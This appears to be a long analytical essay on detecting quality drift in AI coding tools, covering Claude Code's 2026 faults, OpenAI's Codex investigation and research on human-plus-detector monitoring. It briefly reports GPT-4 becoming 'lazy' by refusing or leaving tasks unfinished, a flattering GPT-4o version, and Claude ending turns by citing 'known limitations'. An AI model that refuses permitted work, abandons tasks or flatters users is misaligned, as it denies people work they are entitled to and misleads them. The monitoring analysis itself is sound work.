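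A CUSUM would make better use of the same data. If attempts are independent and one false alarm a year is acceptable, it would detect a fall from 58% to 54% after about 20 days. Detecting it much sooner would require more attempts. One of the creators of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day, which would make one day's results as precise as a month's. But MarginLab estimated in January that running 50 tasks a day through the API would cost $100 to $150 a day, and it was using a $200-a-month subscription instead. At API prices, 1,500 attempts would cost at least $3,000 a day.

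### The January alert

In late January 2026 the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over the past month. Chance would produce a difference that large in about 1 in 400 comparisons if the baseline were known exactly, but in about 1 in 30 if the baseline came from one earlier month. The tracker also repeats the comparison every day, which creates more chances for a false alarm. The alert was reasonable evidence that something had changed, but it could have been false.

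Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that Anthropic had introduced a harness problem on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. The timing doesn't confirm the alert, because the problem could have affected at most three of the 30 daily runs. To lower the monthly average by 4 points, it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 40 points, which any one of the daily results would have revealed. The harness problem may have contributed to the drop, but most of the drop remains unexplained.

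### Three changes in seven weeks

The first change in the spring was to the default for "effort", a setting that lets users control how long Claude reasons before it acts. Opus 4.6 launched in February with effort set to high, and some users complained that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its evaluations had shown that this slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company restored it to high.

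These reports are weaker evidence that people can detect drift than they seem, because a dialog in the program had announced the change and may have prompted people to look for worse answers. But not everyone saw the dialog. One user wrote on Hacker News that they had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", which lost them perhaps a day of work.

The second change, made on March 26, was meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper but expires after an hour without activity. Anthropic therefore began to delete old reasoning when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have done this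 once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster, because each deletion made the cached copy useless.

Anthropic missed the bug in code reviews by people and by AI, in automated tests and in everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause and released a fix on April 10. It later had Claude review the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

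On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 together with a new instruction in Claude Code's system prompt. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

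Anthropic did not publish the size of that evaluation or say how many others it ran. The worst of several noisy results can look like a real loss by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. Removing the instruction was sensible even if the evidence was imperfect, because it had little downside.

Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March. As in 2025, it could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so from outside they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Willison concluded that the complaints stemmed from real problems in the harness, not the models. Some individual complaints may still have been wrong.

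### What the tracker showed

Little public record remains of the tracker's results from March and April. On April 6, StanAngeloff, the Hacker News user who posted *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, noted that the tracker's status was "Nominal". By then the lower default effort had been in place for almost five weeks and the deletion bug for 11 days. This is only one reading from the period, but the tracker's design makes a "Nominal" status unsurprising.

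If MarginLab used the default effort setting, its tests covered the first change, with about four weeks of Opus 4.6 results at high effort before it and about five weeks at medium effort after it. With that much data, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop. The drop Anthropic described as "slightly lower intelligence" may well have been smaller.

The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An automated benchmark works through each task without pausing, so it would almost never trigger the bug, even if it ran 5,000 tasks a day.

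The word limit lasted four days, or about 200 attempts. Detecting a 3-point drop four times out of five takes about 2,100 attempts, or six weeks, even when the baseline is known exactly. Opus 4.7 had no baseline because it came out the day the limit began. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown gives typical pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7, based on the first two weeks after each release. Brown sells access to competing models and reports nothing specific about March or early April. But if the figures are roughly right, the new model raised the score by far more than the word limit could have lowered it.

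A pass rate also doesn't measure much of what users complained about. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass the tests of a related benchmark. A change can pass while ignoring a project's conventions or relying on a crude workaround. The tracker's other measurements might reveal some of what the pass rate misses, for example if Claude Code needed more tool calls to solve the same tasks.

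Some users suspected that Anthropic recognized the benchmark and gave it better service, or that only subscribers got worse answers. MarginLab used a subscription, which is evidence against the second explanation if it was still using one in the spring. The tracker's status on April 6 can be explained without either explanation being true.

### A suspicion turned into measurements

The most detailed complaint was based on logs that users had kept. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted it on GitHub on April 2, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026). It relied on an analysis by Ben Vanik, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), for which he had Claude examine 6,852 session files containing almost 235,000 tool calls. The sessions were from work on compilers and graphics drivers, largely in programming languages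 that the tracker's benchmark does not cover.

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Total edits (calculated from the published figures) | 1,200 | 14,400 | 14,900 |

These counts are useful because a programmer who edits a file without reading it is likely to break something, and anyone with the logs can check them. Vanik also estimated how much Claude was reasoning, using the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning. Signature length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning text. By this estimate, the typical block was two thirds shorter by late February. In March, Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning. Vanik concluded that Anthropic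 had reduced the reasoning and then hidden the evidence.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. Cherny said two other changes could have mattered: the lower default effort, and a switch on February 9 to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides at each turn how long to reason. Vanik's figures support Cherny's claim about the display. The estimated length of the reasoning fell while it was still visible and did not fall further once it was hidden. It was about 560 characters per block in early March and about 600 after March 12.

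The same figures fit adaptive thinking better than the lower default effort, because most of the decline came before the default was lowered. But Vanik replied that reasoning had stayed short for a month with maximum effort and adaptive thinking off. If so, neither of Cherny's two changes explains the March results. The deletion bug doesn't either, because it began on March 26 and the table ends on March 23.

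Much of the measured decline may have come from gaps in the logs and changes in the work. The "good" period contains less than a tenth as many edits as either later period. Vanik acknowledged that most of the January logs were gone. February's are probably incomplete too, because the report lists 5,608 prompts that month but only 1,498 requests to the model, and a prompt normally needs at least one request. Opus 4.6 also launched during the baseline period, so the baseline mixes two models. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, before any of the changes that Cherny or Anthropic's postmortem named.

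The work also changed. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. New projects and less supervision could change how often Claude reads files and how often a user interrupts it, even if the model stayed the same. *Claude Code EAP Report*, which compares one user's sessions with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, raises a similar concern about its own data. All the Opus 4.6 sessions fell within 13 days, so something particular to those days could look like a difference between models.

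The most quoted number is also the weakest. Vanik had written a program that stopped Claude from ending its turn if it used phrases such as "known limitation" or "should I continue?". The program triggered 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But Vanik chose each phrase in response to a specific failure, so the earlier zero is not a fair baseline. The count is also unreliable, because the report's five categories add up to 149 and its daily figures add up to 176. For a fairer comparison, Vanik could have settled on a list of phrases and then counted them in new sessions and in all surviving old ones.

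The evidence that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times comes from two hours of the day with little data. Vanik reports that the typical signature length varied 2.6-fold between hours of the day before Anthropic hid the reasoning and 8.8-fold afterwards. The 8.8-fold figure depends on an hour with just 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the variation afterwards is also 2.6-fold.

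*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a review of the episode, argues that users' measurements held up and only their explanations failed. This is too generous to the log analysis, because a lasting change in the model is only one possible reason for the trends in the table. Running the same prompts on a saved copy of the project each week would have been a better test. The analysis also lacks a similar comparison between a subscription and the API. A commenter on Hacker News asked for one, and it would have directly tested Vanik's claim that Anthropic had limited subscribers.

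The complaint led Anthropic to look at individual failures. Another user sent feedback codes that let Cherny read five conversations, all with effort already set to high. Cherny found that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. This contradicted the idea that users only needed to raise the effort setting. The finding was a promising lead, but five submitted failures cannot show how often Claude answers correctly without reasoning. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the three causes.

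### Settings, limits and a misleading benchmark

Logs gave clearer evidence when they recorded a setting instead of behavior. Sean Swanson analyzed almost 120,000 requests and found that Claude Code had used only a one-hour cache for 33 consecutive days. Five-minute caches reappeared on March 6 and were dominant within two days. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Jarred Sumner confirmed the change and said it was intentional. Because the setting hadn't varied for a month, Swanson could date the change without statistics.

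The change's effect on users was harder to establish. Swanson blamed it for the complaints about usage limits, while Anthropic later blamed the deletion bug. *Thinking Depth Regression* interpreted the postmortem to mean that the bug had also caused the cache pattern, but the bug appeared 20 days after that pattern began. On March 26, the day the bug appeared, Anthropic also made subscribers' limits run out faster at busy times, and it expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. The earlier change, the bug and the faster limits could each have contributed when a user's allowance ran out early.

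Other measurements were misleading. On April 12 the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By Anthropic's account, the announcement came two days after the second fault was fixed and four days before the third began.

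Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that by mid-April, much of the speculation was that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save money or free computing power for newer models such as Mythos. Anthropic denied this, and the postmortem does not support the theory. But it did so while two real faults were still active or only just fixed. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

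### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers have, which would make bugs less likely to go unnoticed because of internal experiments. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual release, which also makes an A/B test possible.

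Broader evaluations address the word limit most directly, because a broader evaluation exposed it. They might not expose another fault like the deletion bug unless some of them imitate how people use the tool. A test could catch such a fault with one session by leaving it idle for an hour, resuming it, and checking after several turns that Claude's recent reasoning is still in the conversation.

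## Codex in October 2025: many complaints and no single large fault

Both of Anthropic's investigations found faults that explained much of what users had described. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025 and found only small faults. The complaints had been growing since around September 15, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for the tool. The Codex team had seen no sign of a decline in its own use of the tool or in its main product metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. It published the results on October 31 in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex.

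### A week of testing explanations

The team first made faults easier to trace. It upgraded the "/feedback" command so that engineers could follow a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had served it, and was soon reviewing more than 100 reports a day. It moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers use. It also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn pieces of code on or off) and began removing 80 more. A small group then spent Monday to Friday thinking up possible causes and testing them one by one.

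| Suspected cause | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse results | Removed it |
| Compaction (summarizing a long conversation to free up space) | More sessions used it over time, and results got worse with each repetition | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
| File editing | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again | Planned limits on risky edits |
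| Slow responses | Measured delays had shortened, but the model sometimes retried tasks with longer and longer time limits | Planned better training |
| Restrictions on which tokens the model may pick | A bug made the model switch languages mid-answer, in under 0.25% of sessions | Prepared a fix |
| Changes to the API | Two extra newline characters, with no effect on performance | None |
| New program versions, web search, new prompts | No loss of quality in evaluations | None |

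The evidence on hardware came from statistical models and evaluations. The team trained the models to relate hourly user retention to details of each request, such as the hardware, the program version and the time of day. With so many details, one could look important by chance, and retention is an imperfect measure of quality, since it rose with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the evaluations, run on each type of hardware, agreed with the models' results on hardware.

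The language bug was rare but could have produced many complaints. If it affected 0.25% of sessions at random, about 1 in 10 people with 40 sessions a month would see it at least once. They would be right to report it, but the bug could not explain complaints about vague answers.

Tibo concluded that no large issue explained a steady decline, and attributed the complaints to smaller faults and shifts in behavior over time. The team did not publish the size of its evaluations, so it is hard to judge how firmly the tests rule out a larger fault. With 1,000 independent tasks on each of two versions and a pass rate of 58%, a test would detect a drop of about 6 points four times out of five, but could easily have missed smaller drops.

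### A fault that the team missed

At least one real fault reached users. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch traces it to version 0.43, which OpenAI released on October 1. A new security measure deleted certain settings before Codex started other programs on the user's computer. Some of those programs needed the settings to find their libraries. Without the settings, they often still worked, but much more slowly. Restoring the settings cut the time for one matrix calculation from 2.71 to 0.24 seconds.

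The fault lasted until January 2026, when johnzfitch reported it with a reproduction and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI's evaluations had covered every version since 0.40, including the faulty one, but they presumably ran on machines that did not depend on the deleted settings. OpenAI's server latency figures would not have shown the problem either, because the slow programs ran on users' machines.

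Some people who complained that Codex was slow were therefore probably right, even though OpenAI's measurements showed it getting faster. But the fault affected only certain setups, mainly in scientific and GPU computing, and nobody has published how many users had those setups. It also began two weeks after the launch of GPT-5-Codex, so it can't explain the first complaints.

### Why complaints rise when the model stays the same

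The simplest reason for the many complaints is growth in usage. Tibo reports, without giving figures, that more people were using Codex and using it more often. If sessions double and the share that end in a complaint stays the same, complaints double too.

The team also found that more sessions relied on compaction and that users were connecting Codex to more outside tools. Its evaluations linked repeated compaction to worse results, and it advised users to keep their setups minimal. However, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model scored three times as high on a set of puzzle games when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction. The trouble in Codex therefore probably came from making summaries of summaries, or from the long tasks that require them.

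The number of turns and tokens per session had held fairly steady for several weeks, so the data do not support longer sessions as another reason.

Users may also have moved on to harder tasks, which would raise the failure rate with no change in the model. For example, if Codex failed at 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, the overall failure rate would rise from 18% to 30% as hard tasks grew from a fifth of a user's work to half. This explanation is conjecture, since the team did not measure task difficulty. More complex setups are at best an indirect sign that tasks became harder.

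The explanation that users' enthusiasm faded is also conjecture, but chance alone would produce some fading. If a model solves 70% of tasks, about 17% of new users will see it solve all of their first five tasks. These users are likely to be the most enthusiastic, and an ordinary month will look like a decline to them. System neglect makes this mistake more likely when the model is stable.

Complaints can also prompt other complaints. *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that continued after the investigation, opens with "Maybe it's me", and the first reply is "So it is not just me!" Another user had read such posts for months and felt they matched their own experience, but could not point to a clear example. Users in another thread, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, were also glad not to be the only ones. A real fault would produce the same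 replies, so the threads show only that users read one another's reports before forming a view.

The complaints may also have come partly from comparisons with other models. In the thread on GPT-5 and its successors, several users judged Codex against Claude and Gemini, and an unchanged model looks worse as its rivals improve.

### The lazy winter of 2023

OpenAI had faced a similar puzzle in late 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, refusing tasks or leaving them unfinished. On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied from the ChatGPT account that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". Some users then proposed that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

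The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task under two system prompts, one dated May and one dated December. According to the results that Willison reproduced, the 477 replies under the May prompt averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 under the December prompt averaged 4,086. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 4 million tries.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that Lynch's test assumes reply lengths follow a bell curve, which they do not. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo found no significant difference with a more suitable test. His objection is weak, because averages of almost 500 replies follow a bell curve closely even when single replies do not. His failure to reproduce the result matters more. His attempt, covered by Science Times (2023), used 240 replies. If that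 means 240 for each month, he had about a 96% chance of detecting a gap as large as Lynch's. If it means 240 in total, the chance was about 74%. Even if the effect was real, replies 5% shorter would hardly explain refusals.

OpenAI never endorsed the winter theory, but it did treat the laziness as real. *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024), published on January 25, announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) reports that Altman announced an improvement to ChatGPT in early February. It also describes a rival explanation from Reddit, that older versions had only seemed better because they were new.

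Users may have correctly noticed the laziness but misjudged when it began. The version they disliked, the November update, was only a few weeks old. OpenAI wrote from the ChatGPT account that separate training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style and in how often they refuse, so the update could have been lazier by accident. People would then have needed some weeks of use to notice. But OpenAI published no measurements of laziness before or after the fix, so this explanation is untested.

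The episode is also the closest thing to a public test of whether people complain about an unchanged model. The test is imperfect because OpenAI vouched only for the model, not for its system prompt or serving software, and did not publish the number of complaints.

### How OpenAI resolved later reports

OpenAI confirmed a fault more quickly in May 2026, after users reported that GPT-5.5 had become worse in Codex. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, shows that the company opened an investigation on May 15, applied a remedy about eight hours later and closed the incident after 32 hours. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes Sottiaux as saying that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" a loss of capability over roughly the previous 48 hours. The users were probably right, but Sottiaux did not describe the issues and no postmortem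 followed, so outsiders cannot check whether those issues caused what users saw.

In August some ChatGPT users suspected that they were getting a smaller model than the one they had selected. One of them wrote in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that the data behind a reply contained the name "gpt-5.5-mini", although the interface displayed "5.6 Sol". OpenAI's staff answered that the company may temporarily limit access to certain models based on account activity, even for paying subscribers, but did not confirm which model this user had received. A recorded model name is still much stronger evidence than an impression of worse answers. A benchmark run from another account could have missed any switch.

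Two incidents in October 2026 are harder to interpret. Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) records a "major" incident on October 13 that affected Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode. On October 27 OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice covering three parts of its API. Eight minutes later, the notice still described only "a potential issue" under investigation. Pingoru's *Degraded Performace on ChatGPT Work* (2026) lists the incident the next day as "minor", again without a cause. On a status page, "degraded performance" can mean slow or failed requests as well as worse answers. So the notice is no evidence that the model's answers had changed, and it does not show that anyone raised a false alarm.

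These later cases also can't show how often users are right, because complaints that lead nowhere tend to fade without an announcement.

### False alarms or small faults

The Codex complaints could have been mostly false alarms. The evaluations found no loss of quality from new versions or prompts, use was growing, and people kept complaining after the team began its fixes. But the deleted settings prove that the team had missed something, which could also explain why the complaints continued.

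The faults the team found support the users' complaints less than they first appear to. Engineers who examine 100 reports a day will probably find a few bugs in a large product in any week. A fault can explain a rise in complaints only if it began or spread at the same time, and Tibo gives no start date for the hardware problem or the language bug. Compaction fits the timing better because its use was growing.

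Complaints grew around the launch of GPT-5-Codex, which was a different model from GPT-5. Users who switched from GPT-5 may have been right that the new model suited their work less well, whether or not it changed after launch. The team did not publish a comparison of the two models. The evidence supports some of the individual complaints but not the belief in a steady decline, and it does not show what share of the complaints were mistaken.

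We don't know the false-alarm rate of users, meaning how often they complain of a decline when the system hasn't changed. OpenAI could measure it by keeping a random group of users on a frozen version, including its servers and prompts, without telling them. Suppose 2 sessions in 1,000 normally lead to a complaint, and the rate among other users rises to 3. If an update caused the rise, a frozen group with 20,000 sessions a week should still produce about 40 complaints a week. About 60 would mean the rise has some other cause.

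The upgraded "/feedback" command could also link complaints to particular faults. Suppose the older hardware served 5% of sessions. If the hardware made no difference to users, about 25 of 500 complaints would come from those sessions. If it doubled the chance of a complaint, about 48 would, which is far more than chance would produce. At 100 reports a day, the team could have made this comparison within a week.

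Neither comparison would show whether users had moved on to harder work. To find out, the team could run both an old version of Codex and the current one on recent tasks. If the old version fails as often as the current one, the change is in the tasks rather than in Codex.

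## Combining people and detectors

Detectors miss faults that nobody thought to score, and people report changes that never happened. To compensate for both weaknesses, a company can use hybrid monitoring, which combines human judgment with a statistical rule in deciding whether to raise an alarm or act on one. How well this works depends first on how many of the alarms are real.

Suppose a company monitors 200 streams, such as refusal rates for different models and languages, and checks each one daily. Each stream gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days on average, so the company gets 73 false alarms a year. If ten real changes occur in a year and the detectors catch all of them, only 10 of the 83 alarms, or 12%, correspond to real changes.

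| Time between false alarms in each stream | Real changes per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 10 | 73 | 12% |
| 10,000 days | 10 | 7 | 58% |
| 1,000 days | 172 | 73 | 70% |

Making false alarms ten times rarer helps a great deal, and according to the delay formula, detection takes only about a third longer. The last row uses the rate that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, a little under one suspected change per endpoint per year. At that rate, most alarms would be right, but many of the changes would not affect users. A company therefore has to decide which changes count before it can say how trustworthy its alarms are.

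### How people respond to imperfect alarms

Pilots and control-room operators have long worked with alarms that are often wrong. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analyzed an automatic detector and the person it alerts as a single system. They showed mathematically that the threshold designers usually chose, which gave the detector alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, is not the best one for the pair.

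For example, suppose a change in the model raises the detector's daily score by two standard deviations on average, and a reviewer has separate evidence of the same quality. If the operator sets the detector to raise false alarms on 1% of normal days, it detects 37% of changes on any given day. A reviewer who sees only the alarms can't raise that figure. If the operator instead allows false alarms on 10% of normal days and the reviewer rejects nine in ten of those false alarms, the pair still has a false-alarm rate of 1% but detects 58% of changes.

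The gain shrinks if the reviewer reads the same replies the detector scored, because the two then tend to make the same mistakes. The example also assumes the reviewer examines every alarm with equal care. With 200 streams, the lower threshold produces 20 false alarms a day instead of 2, and few teams could keep up. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend setting the detector's threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

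The reviewer's standard of proof also has to change with the detector's threshold. When 10 of 83 alarms are real, a reviewer needs evidence about seven times as likely if the system has changed as if it hasn't, just to reach even odds. When 10 of 17 are real, a change is more likely than not before the reviewer looks at any evidence. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* cites earlier research in which people moved their threshold in the direction an automated aid indicated, but not far enough. System neglect would also make reviewers adjust too little.

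In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means carrying on when it is silent. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested the distinction. Its participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to useless ones until the end of the experiment.

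False alarms mainly erode compliance, which is staff's willingness to act on an alarm, while misses erode reliance, their willingness to assume all is well when there is no alarm. In drift monitoring, I expect compliance to adjust to the detector's actual performance faster than reliance does, because staff soon learn that an alarm was false but may never learn that the detector missed something.

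In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots kept a cursor on a target while watching a display for aircraft that would pass too close. In each run of about 14 minutes, an alerting system classified 80 aircraft, 60 of them correctly. It made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in another. With fewer misses and more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alerts less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses.

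This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to drift detection. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were involved in real conflicts, so even the alert with more false alarms was right 72% of the time it sounded. In the example with 200 streams, alerts are right 12% of the time.

The same problem affects the well-known rule of thumb that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. It comes from a 2007 analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who pooled 20 studies and found that people kept depending on poor aids when they should have ignored them. The detectors in the example pass this threshold because they are right on 99.9% of days, but almost all of those are uneventful days when they correctly stay silent. A company that wants to know whether staff will trust its alarms should look at the share of alarms that are right.

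### Formulas against experts

Once an alarm has sounded, a formula can often weigh the evidence better than an expert. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, with those of simple statistical rules. In nearly all of them the rule did at least as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, statistical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts' predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

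Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer is right to ignore the prediction because the formula has no variable for broken legs. Similarly, a person monitoring an AI system for drift could be right to overrule a detector if they know that the test server crashed halfway through last night's run. Overruling the formula requires a specific fact that others can check, not just a general feeling that this case is different. Experts who overrule a formula whenever they have that feeling lose its advantage.

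These studies compared ways of combining information that someone had already recorded, so they provide little evidence about whether people or detectors are more likely to notice a new kind of fault. The GPT-4o testers, for example, had no measure of flattery to combine with their other data.

More recent experiments let people see an AI system's answer before giving their own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 of these experiments. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Part of this loss may be an artifact, because picking the better of two noisy scores afterwards slightly overestimates the better performance.

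The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments with the same design, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

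In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's. Many monitoring teams work this way too, with a detector that raises an alarm and an engineer who can dismiss it. If the detector is better than the engineer at telling whether a refusal rate has shifted, the meta-analysis suggests that letting the engineer overrule it will make that judgment worse. The engineer might still help judge whether the shift matters to customers, which the detector doesn't measure. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, but only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

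### Watching an aid get worse

The closest experiment to drift detection used a factory task. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from 60 people who used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. After at least 60 training trials, in which the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time, each participant completed 100 more. They checked every answer and pressed a button if they judged that the aid had become less reliable. In a third of the scenarios the aid's reliability had not changed, and in the others it had dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points.

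The fitted model gives the following chances that a typical participant would report a failure within 100 trials.

| Aid's initial reliability | No change | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

The participants did better than the urn experiments would suggest, and came close to the performance of a rule that counts the aid's errors. With the same false-alarm rates as the participants, such a rule would detect about 73% of the 5-point drops from 75% and 57% of those from 90%, if errors are independent and the baseline is known exactly. The participants had just seen the baseline and knew that every answer was either right or wrong, advantages that most chatbot users lack.

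The participants also differed widely in how readily they reported failures. According to the model, with the 75% aid and no change, someone one standard deviation more inclined to report than the typical participant would report a failure 75% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less inclined would do so 6% of the time. A company therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate of its own monitors rather than take one from the literature.

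*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller experiment in which 20 students watched a virtual robot arm sort objects into two bins. The arm's accuracy was 25%, 50% or 75%, and it could change during a trial. The students reached conclusions before they had enough evidence for high confidence. Even an ideal observer who knows both possible rates needs about 20 objects on average to tell 50% from 75% with a 5% risk of error either way, which takes 80 seconds at four seconds per object.

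Neither experiment paired people with a detector, and no published experiment appears to have tested a complete hybrid design on drift in an AI system. Medicine seems to offer little evidence, although hospitals already use many AI tools and have good reason to monitor them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, lists several projects that apply CUSUM to medical AI but only a few reports of monitoring in routine operation. The case for each of the four designs below is therefore an inference from evidence about its parts.

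### The detector alarms and a person diagnoses

In the most common proposal, the detector flags a change, and people find out why it happened and whether it matters. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for small medical AI companies, recommends automatic alerts followed by a review in which data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts decide whether to retrain the model or change how staff use it.

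The guide's example of a trigger, an alert if accuracy differs between groups of patients by more than 10%, shows how easily this design can go wrong. If two groups of 100 patients have the same true accuracy of 80%, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 10 points in about 6% of comparisons. With groups of 1,000, it almost never will. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on group size, and a hospital with many small groups will hold many meetings about gaps caused by chance.

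False alarms are the main danger to this design because people stop taking alarms seriously. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety in healthcare AI, reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as they receive more repeated ones. It also describes a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time, so the system that raises the alarms can also drift.

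A company can remove most false alarms before anyone sees them by repeating the test on fresh data. Suppose the repeat has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 90% chance of confirming a real change. It then confirms fewer than 4 of the 73 false alarms a year and 9 of the 10 real changes. Staff have about 13 cases to examine instead of 83, and 71% of them are real. The detector keeps running, so it may still catch the tenth change later. The repeat must use new replies, since testing the same unusual data again would mostly reproduce the original mistake.

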